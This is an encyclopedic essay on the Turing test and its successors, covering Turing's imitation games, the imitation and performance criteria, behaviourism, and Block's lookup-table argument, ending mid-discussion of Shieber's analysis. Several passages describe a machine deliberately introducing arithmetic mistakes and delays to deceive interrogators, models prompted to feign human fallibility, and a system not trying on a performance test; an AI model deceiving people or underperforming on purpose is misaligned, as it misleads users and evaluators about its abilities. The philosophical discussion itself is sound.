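# The Turing test and its successors: defining intelligence by imitation of humans or by general performance

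## What a test of intelligence has to define

The Turing test is a way of deciding whether a machine is intelligent by seeing whether it can pass for a human in typed conversation. Alan Turing, a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about what passing would prove, and computer scientists have proposed other standards, most of which measure how well a machine performs, regardless of whether it resembles a human. The same answer can pass under one approach and fail under the other, as a line in Turing's paper shows.

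In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a game in which an interrogator questions hidden "witnesses" in writing and decides which of them is human. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks a witness to add 34957 to 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

The wrong digit is in the hundreds column, and it is the one a person would get by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens. Turing doesn't comment on the error, and it could be a misprint. But later in the paper he considers the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by setting it sums, since it would never get one wrong. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". Such a program should produce errors like the missed carry and delays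 like the half-minute pause before the answer.

### Two criteria

The imitation criterion is the standard by which a machine counts as intelligent if nobody can tell its behaviour from a human's. Under it the slow wrong answer helps the machine, because people add slowly and drop carries. The performance criterion is the standard by which a machine counts as intelligent according to how well it does across many tasks, whether or not it resembles a human. Under it the same answer loses a mark for being wrong, and perhaps another for taking half a minute. Here are four answers a witness might give to the sum:

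| Answer | Imitation criterion | Performance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 105721, at once | Suspicious: few people add that fast | Right and fast |
| 105721, after 30 seconds | Fits a careful person | Right but slow |
| 105621, after 30 seconds | Fits a person who dropped a carry | Wrong |
| 12, after 30 seconds | Fits hardly anyone; suggests a fault | Wrong |

When a machine is asked to add 34957 and 70764, 105621 and 12 are both wrong answers, but the first helps it pass for human and the second shows that it is a machine. Turing thought a machine with a mechanical fault would probably reveal itself by making the wrong sort of mistake. He distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine does something its designers did not intend, from errors of conclusion, in which it types out something false. A machine that answers 105621 on purpose makes an error of conclusion while working exactly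 as designed. Every error of conclusion counts against a machine under the performance criterion, but under the imitation criterion it needs to make some, of the right sort and at about the right rate.

The same issue arises outside arithmetic. Elsewhere in the specimen dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge in Scotland, and the witness declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. An examiner would give no marks for that answer, but an interrogator looking for a human would find it quite natural.

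The performance criterion has to require success across many tasks, because a pocket calculator gets every sum right and hardly anyone considers it intelligent. Much of the disagreement among people who favour this criterion is over which tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

### Definition, sufficient condition, evidence

A test can serve as a definition of intelligence, a sufficient condition for it, or merely evidence of it. People who argue about the Turing test often have different uses in mind. Choosing imitation of humans or general performance as the criterion doesn't settle what we can conclude when a machine meets it.

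A necessary condition is one that a thing cannot do without. Water and oxygen, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, are necessary for human life but do not guarantee it, since many places with both have no people. A sufficient condition does guarantee the thing. Being a square is sufficient for being a rectangle but not necessary, since many rectangles are not squares. A strict definition supplies a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. For example, the traditional definition of a Cockney covers everyone born within the sound of London's Bow Bells and nobody else.

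If the Turing test is used as a definition of intelligence, every intelligent thing must pass it and nothing else may, so a single intelligent thing that fails or unintelligent thing that passes refutes the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the example of an intelligent machine with moral scruples about lying. The human witness is trying to help the interrogator and will truthfully deny being a machine, so the question "Are you a machine?" exposes the machine, however intelligent it is. This example doesn't refute the weaker claim that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, because that claim allows some intelligent things to fail. An unintelligent thing that passes would refute it, and if the claim is meant to hold as a matter of logic, even an imaginary one would be enough.

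The claim that a pass is evidence of intelligence is weaker and much harder to refute. A pass raises the probability that the machine is intelligent, and later discoveries can lower it again. For example, the philosopher James Moor described a machine that passes but is later found to have been operated by a person by remote control. How far a pass should raise the probability depends on how often intelligent machines pass divided by how often unintelligent ones do.

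Suppose an observer initially gives a machine a 10% chance of being intelligent, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that intelligent machines pass the test 60% of the time and unintelligent ones 10% of the time, so the ratio of the pass rates is 6. A pass multiplies the odds by 6, to 6 to 9, which raises the probability to 40%. A failure multiplies the odds by 40/90, the ratio of the failure rates, which lowers the probability to just under 5%. If unintelligent machines passed as often as intelligent ones, the ratio would be 1 and the observer would learn nothing from a pass, however impressive the conversation.

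On this reading, the value of a pass depends on the length of the questioning, the skill of the interrogator and the human witness, and the number of sessions. Repeating the test makes a lucky pass less likely. A machine with a one-in-ten chance of fluking a session has a one-in-100,000 chance of fluking five in a row, provided the sessions are independent. More sessions don't help, however, if the machine relies on a trick that works on interrogators every time.

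Turing's text best fits the reading that success in the imitation game is evidence of thinking rather than its definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors the same reading. Turing declined to define "think". He thought it absurd to settle the matter by ordinary usage, which would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced the question of whether machines can think with one he called closely related. He also conceded that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does in fact play the game well. Someone who took failure as proof that a machine cannot think would hardly answer that way.

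### Behaviourism

These tests all judge a machine by what it does, so anyone who proposes one may be suspected of behaviourism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes a loose sense of the word from a strict one. Loosely, a behaviourist wants behavioural evidence before crediting a creature with a state of mind, and there is little to object to in that. Strict behaviourism is a family of doctrines. The psychologist John Watson held that psychology should study behaviour and leave mental states alone. B. F. Skinner tried to explain behaviour by stimuli and past rewards, without appeal to inner processes. Philosophers such as Gilbert Ryle held that to attribute a belief to people is just to describe what they tend to do in various situations. These views were popular from about the 1920s through the middle of the century, including when Turing was writing, and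 lost ground as cognitive science matured after 1960.

The view that intelligence consists in passing a behavioural test is close to Ryle's behaviourism, but treating a pass as evidence of intelligence requires behaviourism only in the loose sense.

A well-known difficulty with Ryle's doctrine is that behaviour shows what someone believes only in combination with what that person wants. Turning up at the dentist's at two o'clock is a sign of believing in a two o'clock appointment only if the person wants to keep it. The addition example has the same difficulty, because 105621 is a sign of weak arithmetic only if the witness was trying to get the sum right. A machine that cannot carry types the same six digits as one that carries perfectly but hides it. When a test rewards concealment, as a test of imitation does, the output is no longer a guide to the ability behind it.

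### Acting humanly and acting rationally

In the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort approaches to artificial intelligence into four types, according to whether they aim to match humans or to be rational, and whether they focus on thought or behaviour. Thinking humanly means building programs that reason in the steps people use. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried this with their General Problem Solver, comparing the order and timing of its steps with those of people working on the same problems. Thinking rationally means drawing correct inferences, an approach that goes back to Aristotle's logic. Acting humanly is the approach of the Turing test. Acting rationally means acting to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. Russell and Norvig judge that rational action has prevailed for most of the field's history, in part because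 it can be defined exactly in mathematics.

Acting humanly is the imitation criterion under another name. Acting rationally is close to the performance criterion, but the match is looser because rationality in this sense is relative to an objective that somebody supplies, and a program can be perfectly rational about one very narrow task. If the objective is to pass for a human, the rational answer to Turing's addition problem is the incorrect 105621. The imitation game is therefore itself a performance task, scored by resemblance to a human, and the dispute between the two criteria becomes one over why that task should count for so much.

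### Descartes's two tests

The idea of exposing a machine by talking to it is about three centuries older than Turing. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), the French philosopher Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and copied their actions as far as was practical, and he offered two tests for telling them from real people. One test was language. He accepted that a machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when touched in a certain place, but he argued that it could never arrange words in new ways to reply to whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest person can.

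Descartes's other test was breadth. He argued that machines might do many things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show they acted from the arrangement of their parts and not from knowledge. He wrote that reason is "an universal instrument", available on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action.

The language test is the ancestor of later conversational tests, and there is archival evidence that Turing knew of it when he wrote his paper. The test of breadth has had less attention, though it is an early form of the performance criterion. Descartes treated passing both tests as necessary for reason, and he was sure that every machine would fail them because no machine could, in practice, contain enough separate mechanisms to cope with every situation in life. Turing could answer that a digital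 computer with enough storage and speed, given the right program, can mimic any other machine that moves between distinct states, so nobody has to build a new mechanism for each job. This removes Descartes's reason for thinking that no machine could pass the tests, but it does not supply a program that passes them.

### Language models, prompts and benchmarks

The programs now discussed most often in this debate are language models, the systems behind popular chatbots. According to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, they learn the statistical patterns of human language to predict the next word in a sequence. They produce whole answers and conversations by predicting one word after another. A prompt is the text a person gives the model to work from, such as a question or instructions on how to behave.

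Prompts matter a good deal for the imitation criterion, because the same model can add correctly under one set of instructions and pose as someone bad at arithmetic under another. Cameron Jones, a cognitive scientist who has run Turing tests on recent models, says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* (2026) that with the right prompts advanced models can match the "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" of humans. Fallibility helps a model pass as human, just as forgetting to carry a digit helps the witness in Turing's test.

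A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, a thousand addition problems with an answer key would be a very easy benchmark. Researchers usually apply the performance criterion by using benchmarks, which don't require an interrogator.

### Questions for every criterion

If something unintelligent can pass a test, then passing neither defines intelligence nor guarantees it, and the test's value as evidence depends on how often such passes happen. Any performance test that is too narrow has this problem, as a calculator could pass a test of arithmetic. A program that has learned what interrogators look for, and can do little else, might pass an imitation test.

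An intelligent system can fail either kind of test. It can fail an imitation test because it will not lie about being a machine. It can fail a performance test because the tasks leave out whatever it is good at, or because it does not try to do well. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named for. An intelligence test has less of it if it fails intelligent systems or passes unintelligent ones.

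A test of intelligence has to be practical to run. Turing pointed out that his could be run by recruiting a number of interrogators, having them play the game, and compiling statistics on how often they are right. Descartes's test of breadth can't be run in full, because it covers "all the occurrences of life". An examiner has to choose a sample of tasks instead, and a machine's score then depends partly on who chose the sample.

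## Turing's imitation game

Turing described an imitation game at least three times between 1948 and 1952, changing the rules each time. "The Turing test" usually means the 1950 version, often with a pass mark that he never set.

### Chess in 1948

Turing's earliest version of the game used chess rather than conversation. He described it at the end of *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that was not published until 1968. The game needs three people. A and C are "rather poor" chess players, and B operates a "paper machine", a chess program written as instructions for a person to follow by hand. C sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the paper machine. Only the moves pass between the rooms, and C tries to tell which opponent it is. Turing thought C might find this quite difficult, and he said he had done a rougher form of the experiment.

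This would now be called a two-party test, in which the interrogator faces a single witness and must decide whether it is human. Turing most likely chose poor players because a program simple enough to work by hand plays weak chess, so a strong human opponent would be easy to tell apart from it.

Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) propose another reason in *Turing's First Imitation Game*. They start from Turing's remark elsewhere in the report that a man "approximates a machine" only when he is concentrating and shutting out distractions, as chess players must. They add that weak players find their moves mainly by searching through possibilities, as a program does, while strong players rely more on recognising familiar positions. On their reading, the game shows a human coming to resemble a machine as much as the reverse. The remark about concentration partly supports this reading, but Turing doesn't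 connect it with the chess game, and the studies of weak and strong players that they cite appeared about sixty years later, so the simpler explanation seems enough.

### A man, a woman and a machine

The 1950 paper uses conversation instead of chess, and its game at first has only human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is the woman. They communicate by teleprinter so that C can't hear their voices. The man tries to make C guess wrong. If C asks about his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, however, because the man can say the same.

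Turing then puts a machine in the man's place. He replaces the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. In this three-party test, the interrogator questions one human and one machine and must say which is which.

Turing was careless about who plays B once a machine takes the part of A. Read literally, the passage has the machine pretend to be a woman and compete against a real one, and a few commentators take it that way. But eight pages later, a man plays B. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings in Turing's paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and man, and one machine imitating another. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a reprint of the paper, thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman.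 He points out that Turing spoke of imitating a brain in a 1951 broadcast, without mentioning gender, and said in 1952 that the machine had to pretend to be a man.

### How often is often enough

Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, calls the man-woman game a red herring. Copeland argues that it sets the pass mark, and the wording of Turing's question supports him. The question compares how often the interrogator is wrong in the machine game and in the man-woman game, so an experimenter has to run both to answer it.

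On Copeland's reading, a machine does well enough in the imitation game if it succeeds at least as often as a man pretending to be a woman. The machine's win rate is the share of three-party games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. If the men mislead interrogators in 40% of their games, the machine must win at least 40% of its games against a human, but if the men succeed only 20% of the time, it needs only 20%. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) uses the same scoring.

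The man's success rate is a reasonable baseline because he is also pretending, so his results show how hard it is to fool these particular interrogators. He has much less to fake than a machine does, though, since he and the woman have both had childhoods, eaten meals and caught colds. If men are very good at the game, their success rate approaches the 50% that guessing would give, and a machine has to be almost indistinguishable from a human to match it. The baseline also depends on how different the interrogators expect men and women to be, which has nothing to do with machines.

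According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some commentators instead take the pass mark from a forecast Turing made later in the paper, which works out at a win rate of 30%, while others require the machine to do better than chance. A machine with a win rate of 35% would meet the first standard but not the second. Under Copeland's rule, it would fail if men had a win rate of 40% and pass if they had one of 30%.

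### The forecast

Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He expected them to need a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes. That was about 6,000 times the capacity of the computer then running at Manchester, where he worked, and half of what he estimated the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained.

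Turing predicted what machines would achieve by about 2000, without claiming that this would amount to thinking. A machine could fulfil the prediction while losing 70% of its games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the prediction, which fixes the percentage and the length of questioning, from the test, in which both can be adjusted. If no machine had reached 30% by 2000, Turing would have been wrong about the date, but the test might still be a good one. Organisers of later contests have nevertheless sometimes treated 30% as the pass mark.

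Turing also predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves reads this as a restatement of the first prediction, with the 30% standing for a culture in which such talk has become ordinary. But machines might fool 30% of interrogators while most people still denied that machines think, or people might start speaking of machines thinking for reasons unrelated to the game.

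### The jury in 1952

Turing gave new rules in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. A jury replaces the single interrogator and questions one witness at a time. Each jury must judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the witness is a man, so jurors cannot safely answer "machine" every time. To pass, a machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

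This is again a two-party test, so the jurors can't compare two sets of answers side by side. It also drops the man-woman game, which had supplied the pass mark. Turing didn't say how large a "considerable proportion" was, but he did say that the jurors should not be experts on machines.

*What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum, describes a broadcast in which Turing gave both the jurors and the machine a lot of freedom. Jurors could ask anything, and, as in a law court, their questions didn't really have to be questions. The machine could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like".

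In 1952 Newman asked when a machine would stand any chance with no questions barred, and Turing answered "at least 100 years". That means 2052 or later, whereas the 1950 paper gave a date of about 2000. The two estimates are compatible, because the earlier one allows only five minutes of questioning and lets the interrogator win most of the games. Copeland and Proudfoot, reviewing *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, note that the 1950 forecast could hold even if some questions would expose any machine at once, provided an average interrogator is unlikely to think of them. Turing may also have become more cautious. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a bad reception for the paper had made him so.

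### Replies to three objections

Turing devoted more than half of his 1950 paper to objections and to how someone might build a machine that could play the game. He listed nine objections, three of which have remained central to the debate.

The argument from consciousness came from a 1949 lecture by Jefferson, who said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, none of us could be sure that anyone else thinks, but in practice we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

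He then imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss answers like these as an "easy contrivance".

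This argument works better against the extreme view than against Jefferson, who hadn't said that only the machine itself could know whether it thinks. We also have reasons besides conversation to think that other people have minds, since their brains and bodies are like ours, and a machine that talks well lacks that likeness. Turing accepted that there is something mysterious about consciousness, but he didn't think we had to solve the mystery before answering the question about the game.

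People who make arguments from disabilities grant that machines can do many things but claim that they will never do some particular thing. Turing's examples include being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people concluded this by generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which were built for one narrow purpose and had very little storage. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

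He also answered some of the examples individually. To the claim that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought, he replied that a machine solving the equation *x*² − 40*x* − 11 = 0 has that equation, in some sense, as its subject matter. In the same sense, a machine that helps to write its own programs, or predicts the effect of changes to its own structure, is its own subject matter. He thought someone might make a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but that trying would be idiotic. He conceded that machines' inability to enjoy them mattered a little, because it makes friendship between people and machines harder. He gave no separate reply about kindness or telling right from wrong, so his case on those rests entirely on the point about generalising from too few machines.

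The third objection goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to perform. Turing replied that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to think otherwise, but didn't settle whether the Engine could originate anything. The Engine was a universal computer, so if any other digital computer can originate something, the Engine could have done so too, given enough storage and speed.

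A variant of the objection holds that a machine can never surprise us. Turing said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in working out what to expect. He blamed the objection on the assumption that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer knows the rules of a program but may not know what follows from them. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

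Turing's surprise at what machines did shows that people can't always foresee what a program will do, but not that the program originates anything. He expected critics to credit the surprise to his own mind rather than to the machine. His fuller answer was that a machine could learn.

### The child machine

Turing estimated that sixty people would need about fifty years to write a program for the game by hand. He assumed that the program would take 10⁹ digits and that each person would write about 1,000 digits a day, as he did, and discard none of them. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it.

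Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that something like it would therefore be fairly easy to program. An experimenter would build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can try a change likely to fix it.

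Part of the teaching would use rewards, which make the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and punishments, which make it less likely to. Turing noticed that these signals carry very little information. A child who could learn the poem "Casabianca" only by guessing at the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So he also wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine instructions in a language. He had taught one such machine a few things, but considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

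The child machine weakens Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what somebody knows how to order it to do, because its teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Turing also asked how anyone can be certain that their own original work did not just grow from a seed planted by teaching.

Earlier in the paper, Turing had the machine put errors into its sums on purpose to mislead the interrogator. Here he expected human fallibility to arise naturally in a machine that learns from teaching, since learned processes are never completely reliable. He told readers to reconcile the two passages.

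Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that the test is for machines that learn, and that one engineered specifically to pass doesn't qualify. His best evidence is a lecture from about 1951, in which Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences so that it develops into a structure chosen in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". But in the 1950 paper Turing wrote of a machine "programmed for playing the game" and of preparing one for its part by teaching it, and in 1952 he allowed the machine all sorts of tricks. Turing plainly hoped that a learning machine would be the one to succeed, but it is much less clear that he would have disqualified any other kind.

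### Why failing proves little

Turing thought people might criticise the game for being too hard on the machine. A man who tried to pass for a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. By the same reasoning, Turing conceded that machines might do "something which ought to be described as thinking" but is "very different from what a man does". He repeated the idea in a letter to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley in about June 1951, saying that nobody would ever make a man by programming a computer: "It'll just be another species of the thinking genus."

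Copeland concludes that success in the game is at most a sufficient condition for thinking and can't define it, since a thinking machine might fail. He finds no evidence that Turing meant success to be sufficient in every conceivable world, as a definition would require. He takes Turing to claim only that, in the actual world, anything that plays the game well thinks.

### What Turing was trying to do

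Many writers have nevertheless called the game an operational definition, which identifies a thing with the procedure for detecting it, as if temperature were whatever a thermometer reads. Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French both used the phrase, and the philosopher Ned Block called the game a behaviourist definition. The text gives this reading some support, since Turing called the game a "criterion for 'thinking'", offered his new question as a replacement for the old one, and thought the old one "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But his concession about unfamiliar kinds of thinking and his later remarks seem decisive against it. In the 1952 broadcast he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking." He preferred to call machines that passed "Grade A" machines, because calling the game a test of thinking would beg the question.

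James Moor argued in 1976 that the game is a way of gathering inductive evidence about whether a machine thinks. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* credits Moor and Copeland with showing that Turing never presented the game as part of a definition. Moor's reading fits the repeated trials of 1952 and the comparison with an oral examination, which gives examiners good but fallible evidence that a student understands something. But Turing also called the question of whether machines can think "meaningless", and if it is, nothing can be evidence for an answer to it. He wasn't consistent about this, however. Soon after proposing the replacement question, he said that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem", since people would disagree about whether the new question was a fair substitute. In 1952 he said the two questions were not the same but were near enough for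 the purpose.

Proudfoot reads Turing as holding that intelligence depends partly on how observers respond, somewhat as being funny depends partly on whether people laugh. Her best evidence comes from the 1948 report, where Turing wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. One person might find a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, did not. This would explain why he wanted interrogators who were not experts. Gonçalves connects the same passage with what is now called the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. But the passage is about when people *regard* something as intelligent, and Turing could have believed it while thinking that some of those people are mistaken.

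Gonçalves regards the game as a thought experiment that Turing designed to answer his critics, and cites the events of 1949 as evidence. Until then, Turing had used chess as his main example of machine intelligence. At a Manchester seminar that October, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that machines could play chess only because its rules can be specified. Jefferson had already argued in a lecture that speech separates humans from other animals, and Turing marked a passage in it about Descartes and parrots. Conversation was therefore the ability that would impress both men.

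Gonçalves traces the woman in the game to Jefferson too. In the lecture, Jefferson discussed the mechanical tortoises built by the neurologist Grey Walter. He imagined a real tortoise finding one of them "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate", and he attributed such differences in behaviour to sex hormones. The real tortoise exposes the fake, as B tries to do in the 1950 game, and in the man-woman version the impostor fakes his sex. The parallel is striking, but the evidence is circumstantial, since Turing quoted the lecture at length and never mentioned the tortoises.

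There is a strong case that Turing was replying to Jefferson and Polanyi, but he may still have meant people to play the game. He said he had carried out a version of the chess experiment, he specified the interrogator and the length of questioning in his forecast, and he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves treats that sentence as rhetoric, noting that Turing had just described two of his own analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief". Turing's friend Robin Gandy also remembered the paper as propaganda, and recalled him reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. But Turing could have enjoyed provoking his critics and also wanted to see the experiment done.

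## Whether imitation is enough: the lookup table and the Chinese room

Turing conceded that a thinking machine might fail the imitation game, so critics who wanted to show that passing is not enough had to describe something that passes without thinking. Two philosophers, Ned Block and John Searle, did so at about the same time. Block imagined a machine that finds every reply in an enormous table. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know, by following rules. Block was arguing about intelligence and Searle about understanding, so a good reply to one may not answer the other, though people often mention them together.

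### Block's improved criterion

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block first revised the Turing test so that his argument would apply to its strongest version. One fault was that the result depended on the interrogator. An expert might recognise an intelligent machine by its "machinish" style and so fail it, while a gullible person might credit ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist, with a mind. Block thought it silly to make the nature of thought depend on how gullible people are. He therefore dropped the interrogator and supposed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence, though he doubted that anyone could.

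He also changed the criterion from what a system does to what it has the capacity to do. A paralysed person and a clever person playing dumb both give no sensible replies, but have the capacity to give them. The resulting definition of conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

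This definition withstands the usual objections to behaviourism. An actor can pretend to be in pain, so behaving as if in pain doesn't guarantee pain. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, whatever the question, without being intelligent, though Block's machine is meant to be a counterexample.

### The lookup machine

Suppose the test lasts an hour. A person can type only so much in that time, on a keyboard with only so many keys, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers lists them all, throws out every conversation in which the second party doesn't make sense, and stores the rest in the machine.

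When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line of that conversation. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth line, and so on until the hour is up.

Block also described a smaller version, in which the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each thing the interrogator might say next, forming a tree of conversations. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her at a teletype. Block later called her Aunt Bubbles in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, where she answers a line of gibberish by saying that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

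The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Philosophers now call it Blockhead. His argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any remarks, nothing unintelligent could have that capacity.
2. A lookup machine could have it.
3. A lookup machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore intelligence is not the capacity to reply sensibly to any remarks.

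A person with the same capacity would be intelligent, so Block argued that the difference lies in how the person and the machine produce their replies. He used the term psychologism for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it.

One objection is that this reasoning would rule out intelligence in any machine, since programmers think of what goes into all of them. Block answered that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, much as children's intelligence is theirs and not their parents'. If the lookup machine makes a clever pun, however, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compared the lookup machine to a man who seems brilliant at chess until somebody finds out that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves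 against the other.

Block's argument doesn't depend on the machine borrowing its intelligence from its programmers. He added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing would be just as elementary. He also didn't require an intelligent machine to work as people do. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but reasoned by quite different methods. The lookup machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, though Block admitted that he couldn't say exactly what this richness is. This gap doesn't defeat his argument, since we can reject a definition of life that makes paper clips alive without having a better definition.

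### The size of the table

If the interrogator had only ten possible remarks to choose from at each of 100 turns, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a machine that stored each conversation on a single atom would need the atoms of 10²⁰ universes.

Real interrogators have far more than ten choices. Block started from an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences and assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. He allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for a conversation of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000.

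Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. A married bachelor is impossible under any laws of physics, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. If "intelligent" meant having the capacity for sensible conversation, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be just as impossible, but we can describe such a machine without contradiction.

This reply defeats the view that passing the test defines intelligence or logically guarantees it. It does little against the claim that passing is good evidence of intelligence, because no actual pass could come from a machine that can't exist.

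Block suggested some ways to make the machine physically possible. One was to hold the conversation in Basic English, which has only 850 words. But there are still about 10²⁹³ ways to string together 100 words from a list of 850, and discarding the ungrammatical ones would leave far too many to store. A better suggestion was a hybrid that combined a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. People in long conversations get bored, misread things and ramble, so a machine that had to do only as well as they do could have many similar lapses and still pass. Counting possible conversations isn't enough to rule out such a hybrid.

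### What a short test can sample

An hour of questioning covers only a tiny part of what an interrogator could ask. The philosopher Daniel Dennett did not think this was a great weakness. In *Can Machines Think?* (2004), a chapter first published in 1985, he defended the test as a quick probe. He argued that because the interrogator may ask about anything, a witness can't prepare for the few questions that come up, so one that handles them well can almost certainly handle many others.

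The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) quantified this idea in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. In an interactive proof, one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable challenges. Suppose Peter claims that two complicated networks have different structures, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its layout and asks Peter which one it was. He can work it out if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. By repeating the test, Victoria can make her chance of error as small as she likes, though she never gets a proof in the ordinary sense.

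Shieber treated a series of Turing tests in the same way. Say that a witness has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. If a witness without this capacity is given *k* sequences chosen at random, the probability that it replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of them is less than *e*^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

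This deals with luck, but Block's machine doesn't rely on luck, because it has the general capacity. Shieber's second step was to ask how much storage the machine would need. A table that covers only the questions actually asked can be small, but one that covers half the questions somebody *might* have asked grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so a memorising machine with limited storage can only keep going for a limited time.

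To set a generous limit, Shieber assumed that the accessible universe holds one bit in every region of space about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the smallest scale he thought could hold information. The total is fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 670, and English carries about one bit of information per letter, so the machine could cope with about 670 letters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at a normal speaking rate.

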